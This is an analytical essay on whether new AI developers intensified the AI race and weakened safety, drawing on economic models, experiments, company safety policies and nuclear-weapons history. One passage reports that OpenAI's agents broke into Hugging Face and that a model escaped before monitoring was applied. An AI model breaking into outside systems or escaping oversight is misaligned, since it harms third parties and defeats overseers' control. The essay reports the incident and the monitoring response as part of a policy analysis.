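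Gan tries to quantify a race during an AI *takeoff*, here the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, so a company must decide whether another month of delay is worth it.

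A company accepts the month only if it reduces the total hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, which Gan calls the company's hurdle. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The first part, *Nr*, is the loss from waiting, *r*, multiplied by *N* because a company counts only one *N*th of the hazard it adds. The second part is the business a company can take from its *N* − 1 rivals by arriving earlier, the same incentive that Mankiw and Whinston described. With three companies, waiting contributes 0.75 percent a month and taking rivals' business contributes 7.5 percent. If one rule set the speed for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent, because no company could gain a lead.

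| Companies | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability, and chose κ to produce that behavior. The row for three racing companies is therefore an input, and the other rows show how the model responds to changes, so none of the rows is a forecast.

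The results are also sensitive to those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it by 21 points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three companies race as fast as Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. Companies in the model also earn nothing from customers along the way, which makes it too easy for four of them to put 95 percent of their computing power into capability.

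Making a lead less decisive can reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor. With three companies, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent if a lead is half as decisive, and to 53 percent if the third company is removed. Tan's proposal to share the prize would work similarly and leave all three companies in place.

In the main calculation, Gan also assumes that adding a company leaves the industry's total danger unchanged at any given speed, so each company's system must become less dangerous whenever another company joins. This assumption isolates the effect on incentives, but in reality a new company would not make OpenAI's models safer.

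When Gan instead gives each system a fixed danger of its own, the contest part of the hurdle is proportional to (*N* − 1)*p*/(*N*(*N* + *p*)), where *p* is the prize divided by what a company keeps if it survives without winning. This is the same expression as Polborn's pressure. Gan sets *p* at 3, so the pressure is greatest with three companies. The hurdle is about 7.5 percent with two companies, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five.

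The two models agree that a fourth or fifth competitor doesn't necessarily make each developer less careful, but they disagree about the total danger. In Polborn's model, a second system with the same freedom adds no danger, because either both systems pass the unknown limit or neither does. In Gan's model, each system is another chance for something to go wrong, and the total risk rises with each added company, from one to five. If five companies were each as careful as they would be in a market of two, together they would still produce two and a half times the hazard.

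### What makes rivals slow down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that an extra competitor can help if it puts safety ahead of speed. A government project with that priority would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more cautious, UChicago Harris reports. The same applies to a private company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly. Its rivals can then slow down too, because they need less speed to beat it.

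A government project meant to beat China would instead add a fast competitor with a great deal of money.

In Gan's model, restraint by one company lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of three companies cuts its capability research to the level the rule would require, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring.

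The response also depends on the number of rivals. When one company slows down slightly, the others slow down if *p* is above *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is below. At Gan's value of *p* = 3, a single rival slows down, two rivals do not react, and three rivals speed up. Rivals may therefore be more likely to follow a careful company's example when there are few of them.

In the model, open publication slows the race surprisingly well. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and research by any company would move all of them closer to danger. Each would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This supports the early OpenAI idea that openness could calm a race, but only in an ideal form, because delaying publication or keeping any research private brings back part of the contest. Gan also leaves out foreign developers, who could read the findings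 without slowing down.

The White House Accord's audits do not slow the race in this model, but they might lead companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Companies would lose some of the benefit by racing faster in response. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4 percent.

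### When companies wait for each other

Competition can also make companies too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release an AI now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. If one company releases early and its AI turns out to be unsafe, that company can withdraw it, and both companies learn from the failure.

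If private tests are good and being first is valuable, both companies may release too early. If private tests are poor, both would learn much more from an early release, but each would rather wait for the other to release first. Fewer companies may then release early than would maximize their joint profit. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but "entry" here means releasing a product early, so the term does not mean that the industry has too few companies.

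As AI becomes more likely to be unsafe, the companies in the model go from releasing too early to releasing too little. When the risk is higher still, neither company releases early, which also maximizes their joint profit.

Companies are more likely to rush when their technology is similar. A head start helps a company most when its rival also has a safe product, because otherwise there is little competition to beat. If each company's AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 64 percent of the time when those chances are independent, but 80 percent of the time when the AIs are so similar that they succeed or fail together. A newcomer founded by a rival's former researchers may well use similar methods, so it could add to the rush even if its founders are careful.

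This model suits harms that a company can stop by withdrawing its product. Nobody can learn from a rival's experiment if it causes an irreversible catastrophe, so the incentive to wait is weakest for the disasters that worry the founders most.

### Testing the race on people and language models

The models assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave. They paired participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

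Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize but might suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum was 90 percent and when it was 60, though they had predicted safer play at 90. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

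In further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the most consistent pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players significantly less likely to choose Unsafe in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.

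The experiment supports the idea that developers hurry when their rivals do, but it provides little evidence about the effect of adding competitors, because every race had two players. The setback also hurt only the winner, so no player had to fear a rival's mistake.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in August and added races with three, four and five players. Over the first five rounds of the two-player game, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 percent for the Gemini models.

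Larger groups did not produce a steady trend in either of the two small OpenAI models that played the longer series of 180 races.

| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

This is weak evidence that the number of players doesn't matter, because adding players also changed the payoffs. When everybody chose Safe, each player gained 0.33 points a round in a group of three but lost 0.2 in a group of five. Instructions had a much larger effect than group size. Telling a model to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one increased its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

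The models may not have understood the game, either. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Company executives would presumably do better, but they would also face investors, employees and public opinion, which the game leaves out.

### Facts that could settle the disagreement

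| Source | Main assumption | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Mankiw and Whinston | A newcomer takes business from existing firms | Too many firms enter |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide a fixed pool of resources | More firms make AGI arrive sooner and less safely |
| Tan | Two players each expect the other to release | Both release too early |
| Polborn | The least restrained system determines the danger | A third developer adds pressure only if winning outweighs catastrophe |
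| Gan, main version | Companies divide a fixed total danger | Each extra company makes the others race harder, up to a limit |
| Gan, alternative version | Each company adds its own danger | Pressure peaks at three companies, but total risk rises up to five |
| Choi and colleagues | Two companies can learn from each other's releases | They may release too early or wait too long |
| Pham and colleagues | Language models play three to five competitors | No steady trend |

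Records of chip purchases and hiring could test some of these assumptions by showing whether a newcomer mostly takes resources from existing developers or brings its own. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits better if the newcomer mostly takes resources, while Gan's fits better if it brings its own, because each company in Gan's model keeps its computing power when another joins.

Outside evaluators could give every company's AI systems the same safety tests and compare the failures. An extra developer adds less danger of its own if the systems fail the same tests, as in Polborn's model, but the dangers add up if they fail different ones, as in Gan's.

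In Gan's main calculation, a one-month lead improves a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 8 percent. The leader has changed several times in 2026, so researchers with revenue data could test how decisive a lead is by checking how many customers switched companies each time.

*p* is harder to measure, because executives have reasons to hide how much they want to win and how much they fear a particular rival. Their willingness to sign a binding agreement to share the prize would be better evidence than their speeches.

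The most direct test would compare the share of computing power and staff time that each developer gives to safety before and after a new competitor appears. Embedded evaluators could record these shares when future competitors enter. The available evidence on the entry of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is less direct. It consists of what their rivals released, how quickly they released it, and which precautions they took.

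## Whether the new companies sped up AI and lowered caution

The clearest case of a developer changing course because of a rival began in late 2022. Until then, the companies with the strongest chatbots mostly kept them private. Google showed its conversational model LaMDA to developers in May 2021 but didn't open it to the public. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the models already available had narrowed.

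OpenAI narrowed that gap by releasing ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, OpenAI rushed because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If so, Anthropic's restraint didn't keep it from provoking OpenAI, which could guess that Anthropic had a comparable model but couldn't see that Anthropic meant to keep it in the laboratory.

### What ChatGPT changed at Google

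Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup, because wrong answers would do more harm to its reputation. The next month, The New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and opened it to the public in March. That spring, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn."

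In August 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that, if the choice had been his, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This fits his earlier plan to take the final stages of development slowly, though it is easy to say in hindsight.

The word "recalibrate" is stronger evidence than the launch dates, because Google's staff used it among themselves to discuss how much risk the company would accept. But the risk Dean had described was mostly that Google would embarrass itself. Google's earlier caution protected its search business as well as the public, and a company can accept more wrong answers from a chatbot without becoming careless about catastrophes. Public release also exposed failures that private testing had missed.

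Google later put OpenAI under pressure in turn. It released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* describes OpenAI going into a "code red" to keep up. At the start of December, Altman told his staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said that the extra attention had helped but that the model had been in the works for months. The code red moved people between projects, but there is no public evidence that it led OpenAI to drop a safety test.

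Hassabis told Axios at Davos that Google felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about revenue sources such as advertising. OpenAI, which was projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026, had begun testing ads. Companies facing the same rivals can therefore feel very different pressure, depending on how long they can afford to wait for more revenue.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

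All three leading companies state in their safety policies that what rivals do can affect their own precautions. These statements are stronger evidence of rivals' influence than launch dates, for which executives can always give another reason.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed.

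OpenAI added its clause on April 15, 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would have to do first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
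- keep its own safeguards more protective

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at once. One weakness is that nothing on the list requires OpenAI to restore the old rule if the rival later improves its safeguards. Another is that more rivals mean more occasions to use the clause. If each rival has a 10 percent chance in a given year of releasing a high-risk system without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two rivals and 41 percent with five.

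Anthropic's change was the largest. In its original September 2023 policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic listed separately what it would do regardless of competitors and what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the second list unilaterally. Kaplan told Time, as quoted in PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

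An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company still promises and how those promises depend on its competitors. The wording below is from the July version, which was still current in December.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
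| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

One close rival is enough to cancel the promise in the first row. The second row applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, which becomes less likely as their number grows. If each independently has an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them do is 64 percent with two competitors and 33 percent with five.

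In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the "highly capable" threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The term refers to AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. With OpenAI and Google so close behind or ahead, Anthropic would find it hard to show that no competitor will soon catch up, so its promise to delay as a clear leader probably does not bind it. The delay it announced that month was voluntary. Since April its policy has stated that it may pause even when none of these situations applies.

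There is a sound argument for such clauses in cases of misuse. One company's safeguards may achieve little once a rival has released an equally capable system without any, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one source and will use the unguarded system. The argument fails for loss of control if the dangers from separate systems add up. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could account for this difference, but OpenAI itself would assess that risk.

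The clauses are good evidence that companies think rivals should affect their precautions, but weaker evidence that rivals have already affected those precautions. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen."

OpenAI also became more careful in the summer of 2026, during a very close race. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest frontier run on hold. It also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 percent more computing. On the same chips, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks, a long delay when the lead can change within days.

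OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. A company under less pressure might have checked more thoroughly, but nothing he said supports blaming the race. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, but it still used the existing version on September 1 when it judged that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

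### Where the acceleration came from

AI has been improving faster, but most of the measured causes are technical. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, finds that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work step by step before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning (Epoch AI). Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, again driven by reasoning models.

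The 17 months after ChatGPT's release fall in the slower period, which does not fit the idea that it started a race and progress immediately sped up. But companies need time to turn new money into data centers and data centers into models, so we should expect any effect to be delayed. The new method also came first from OpenAI, a company founded as a counterweight. DeepMind had specialized in reinforcement learning since before OpenAI existed and might have built reasoning models itself, but nobody knows how much later.

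The more recent speed-up has a different cause. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026)). METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research, though it thought other factors had influenced the speed-up of late 2025 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

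Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. By METR's guess, AI assistance accounts for about 8 of the extra 10 points. That leaves about 2 for all other direct causes combined, such as more chips, staff and money, and any extra effort prompted by competition.

The figures are uncertain. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, which could mean the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated the overall benefit of AI assistance at only 15 to 20 percent, even though AI had made engineers 60 percent faster, because engineering is only one part of research and researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

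The same essay attributed perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing and data. Kaplan agreed in December 2026 that algorithms have dominated recent gains, adding that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach a given capability with about a sixth of the computing they needed a year earlier. Chips still matter because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on them. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

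*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power makes AI better. OpenAI's revenue was a reported $28 million in 2022 and, after ChatGPT, reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, although the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently.

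ChatGPT may therefore have sped up AI more by attracting customers than by frightening Google. A company with no rivals could have found those customers too, and would have had the same reason to spend the revenue on chips. But Google had a working chatbot for at least 18 months without selling it, which suggests that it was in no hurry to look for chatbot customers while its search business was profitable.

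No estimate gives rivalry its own percentage, and none could, because rivalry is a reason for doing things that the estimates already count under other headings. A company might buy chips because it fears a competitor or because customers are waiting, and the chips add the same computing power in both cases. AI-assisted research would also appeal to a lone developer, since it saves labor. It is less clear whether that developer would use a new model to help build the next one before it had finished testing the new model, and outsiders have little evidence on this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

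### Are later entrants less careful?

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause that Musk signed, grades AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers received grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI smarter than people.

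Later-founded companies did not consistently get lower grades. DeepMind, the oldest of the main developers, scored slightly below two of the companies founded to improve on it, while xAI, founded in 2023, scored far below all three. Meta also got a low grade, though it had been doing AI research for two years when OpenAI was founded. A new entrant can be better or worse than the incumbents, so it is not absurd to found a counterweight in the hope of raising the average. But the freedom to enter that allowed Anthropic to form also allows companies with much lower grades, such as xAI.

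These grades favor public documents and stated policies, which are easier to compare than conduct. The index also came out before the break-in at Hugging Face, before Anthropic weakened its promises, and before the first embedded evaluators. It can't show whether xAI's arrival made Google less careful, because the first edition dates from 2024 and there are no grades for Google from before xAI arrived.

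### The world without the newcomers

All of this evidence is limited because nobody has observed a world in which DeepMind didn't face OpenAI, or OpenAI didn't face Anthropic. Amodei described the theory behind Anthropic in terms of such a world, saying the company could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist." He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real," so his claim rests on a judgment about whether the company lowers risk more than the race raises it.

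The best argument that the new companies mattered a great deal is that DeepMind was slow to accept that making models much larger would make them much better. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence." OpenAI bet on size, released the product that created the market, and trained the people who went on to found Anthropic. The hurried decisions of 2022 and 2023 came from OpenAI's worry about Anthropic and Google's worry about OpenAI, and had little to do with China. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind might have spent years longer on games and proteins, with less investment and no competitor forcing it to release a chatbot.

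Skeptics can answer that the means to build advanced AI were spreading anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and anyone with enough chips could use it. Chinese developers would probably have entered the race whatever Musk and Altman did. Even DeepMind might not have stayed slow, since Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race."

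The fall in the computing needed to reach a given AI capability supports this view. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate that this amount falls about threefold a year. MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16- to 60-fold a year, although a few models raise that estimate because their developers used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. The table shows how long a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need to wait before it could match what the leader can do today.

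| Yearly fall in computing needed | Wait |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

On these figures, removing any one company would delay the others by a few years at most. But this estimate holds only if there is a leader to catch up with. Followers needed less computing power partly because OpenAI and others had already shown what worked, published some of it and proved that customers would pay. The speed of imitation therefore gives little reason to think somebody else would have gone first, though it is a good reason to think somebody would soon have matched OpenAI.

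A few years' delay in the 2010s may not have helped much. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, researchers would have learned even less from extra time before then. Extra time is more useful now, but how much any one company can take depends partly on how many close competitors it has. Anthropic's policy explicitly ties its obligation to wait to having a clear lead. The greater harm from the new companies' entry could therefore be that it made stopping harder in 2026, even if it hardly changed when powerful AI arrives.

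Better evidence exists inside the companies. Google's records would show how long its safety reviews took before and after November 30, 2022, and which objections its executives overruled. For every developer, researchers could check whether the time between the end of training and release was shorter when a rival had just launched something. They would need to allow for better testing tools, which also shorten reviews. The case against new companies entering the field would be much stronger if that time shrank mainly after a rival's launch and the tests that developers dropped were the ones for severe risks.

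OpenAI and Anthropic have each recently published how their models' *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training, has fallen over time. A faster fall after a competitor's launch would suggest that rivalry speeds up progress. But Kaplan notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, to which Epoch AI attributes much of the acceleration since 2024. OpenAI's data also begins with GPT-3.5, when Anthropic already existed, so it can't be used to compare progress before and after Anthropic's founding.

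Anthropic's decision to put off its next big training run until January 2027 is a small test of whether one company's restraint spreads to its rivals. It does if OpenAI and Google add safety work of their own in those weeks. If they bring their launches forward instead, the pressure to race comes from the rewards of winning, and a careful competitor can do little to relieve it alone.

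## What counterweights did in earlier technology races

No one can know how AI would have developed over the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic, but the effects of older counterweights have had up to eighty years to appear. Most of these counterweights involve nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, and individuals gave away its secrets, to prevent someone else from having a monopoly on it.

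### The bomb built against Germany

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, made the first detailed argument that an atomic bomb would work. They showed that a moderate amount of enriched uranium would make an extremely powerful bomb. They worried that Germany might already be building one, and they saw no defense except the threat of a similar bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* calls this the first statement of mutual deterrence. Frisch and Peierls recommended starting production as soon as possible so that Britain would have a counterweight, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

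Their fear was reasonable. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* dates Germany's uranium program to five months before President Roosevelt read Albert Einstein's warning. But in January 1941 the German physicist Walter Bothe miscalculated and ruled out graphite for reactors, which left only expensive heavy water. American scientists had recently begun to keep their results secret, so the Germans could not find the mistake by reading journals. By mid-1941 German researchers doubted that any nuclear weapon was feasible, and they made little progress from 1942 onward.

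For most of the war, Germany, the Manhattan Project's only serious competitor, had nearly stopped working on a bomb. The Allies knew almost nothing of this, and the project's scientists believed they were in a race.

Some physicists on both sides also feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Polborn cites the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who thought this possibility helped put Hitler off building a bomb. Cost and doubts about feasibility probably mattered more. The Americans calculated that the risk was tiny and continued. Polborn thinks such a calculation deserved little trust, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. A later hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had wrongly thought lithium-7, one of its ingredients, was almost inert.

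The Allies got good evidence about Germany's atomic program in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed their armies through Europe, found German documents in Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes him noting that this was eight months before the first American test. The Department of Energy says the last fears of a German bomb ended in April 1945, when the team captured most of Germany's uranium. Even by that later date, the original reason for building the bomb had disappeared three months before the first test.

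Joseph Rotblat, the Polish physicist who had helped start Britain's atomic work, asked to leave the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. His faith in the project had already suffered that March, when its director, General Leslie Groves, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Recalling the remark some forty years later in *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat vouches for its meaning but not its exact words.

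Rotblat also describes why other scientists stayed, including many who had joined out of fear of Germany. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race. By then the project had its own momentum and a different enemy, and Rotblat never expected Groves to end it.

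### A spy who feared an American monopoly

Theodore Hall, who arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 at 18, shared Rotblat's worry but decided to help the Soviet Union build its own bomb. That October, on a trip to New York for his nineteenth birthday, he looked for a Soviet agent and found one. He later passed along details of the implosion trigger he was working on, using a friend as courier.

Hall explained himself only near the end of his life. In a written statement in 1997, he said he had thought an American monopoly dangerous and had at first planned just one brief meeting, to tell the Soviets that the project existed. The next year he told CNN that a monopoly "could turn one nation into a menace," as Germany had become under the Nazis, and that breaking it was the right thing to do. According to Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, his widow remembered him saying in 1947 that he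 had feared the United States would become very reactionary after the war and dictate to everyone else. If her memory is right, Hall did not make up the motive in old age to excuse himself.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, was also spying for the Soviets at Los Alamos, though he and Hall didn't know about each other. Because their reports agreed, the Soviets had more reason to trust both. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* reports an estimate that the two brought the Soviet bomb forward by two to five years. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, so by this estimate the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted until between 1951 and 1954.

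Americans disagreed about how surprising the test was. Houghton writes in a dissertation on scientific intelligence that it came almost four years before American security experts expected it. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Harold Agnew*, the former Los Alamos director remembered it as only "a little sooner than we had expected."

President Truman responded by pursuing the hydrogen bomb, a more powerful weapon. On January 31, 1950, four days after Fuchs signed a confession, Truman ordered work on it to continue, and six weeks later he made it an all-out program. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the Fuchs case definitely influenced the second order, but it is unclear whether it affected the first. The first American hydrogen bomb, tested in November 1952, had twice the power of all the explosives used in the Second World War. The Soviet Union tested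 a hybrid design nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

Hall assumed that a standoff would lead to a ban on nuclear weapons, as had happened with germ and chemical weapons. The Nation concedes that he was wrong, but credits the early Soviet bomb with disrupting American plans for a preemptive attack. Military planners prepare for many wars that no president means to start, so the plans are weak evidence that an attack was coming. A better argument for Hall is that the only two nuclear attacks in history took place when only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. But the United States kept its monopoly for another four years without launching a third.

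Other scientists who feared the monopoly tried to end it openly. Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project, but Churchill talked Roosevelt out of it. That left the decision to share information to whoever was willing to act alone, which fits the unilateralist's curse.

Governments also tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control uranium mining and every other dangerous step toward a bomb. The United States would scrap its bombs, but only once the agency was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either plan would have left one side vulnerable for a time and forced to trust the other, and the talks failed.

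### Britain, shut out by its ally

Britain shows most clearly what can happen when a leader excludes a capable partner. In September 1941 it became the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb, and it showed little enthusiasm when Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy."

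But wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. By July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, was advising Churchill to move the work to America. By then the American project had grown so fast that its leaders were reluctant to let the British in.

The Quebec Agreement merged the British and American bomb projects in August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over American use. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, Britain sent a team of 19 scientists to Los Alamos, and Churchill approved the use of the bomb against Japan on July 1, 1945. Roosevelt had also agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war, but he told nobody in his government, and the promise was not kept after his death.

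In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a note calling for "full and effective cooperation." Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, thought this entitled Britain to American help with the reactors it wanted to build. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* records Attlee's complaint that the Americans would cooperate over uranium supplies, where they gained most, but would not share the information that would most benefit Britain. Congress settled the argument in August 1946 with the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with allies.

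In October 1946, Attlee's two chief economic ministers objected that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for an enrichment plant. In January 1947, Attlee and five other ministers met without them and secretly authorized a British bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain should not "acquiesce in an American monopoly." Britain tested its bomb on October 3, 1952.

American exclusion was only one of Britain's reasons for building a bomb. *What's the Context?* (2022), an account by a British government historian, also lists fear of the Soviet Union, the wish for independence and hopes of industrial recovery. NATO did not exist yet, so no ally had promised to defend Britain with nuclear weapons. Britain's effort also began before the exclusion became law. Attlee told ministers in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great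 city, and his government approved a reactor to make plutonium that December, eight months before the McMahon Act.

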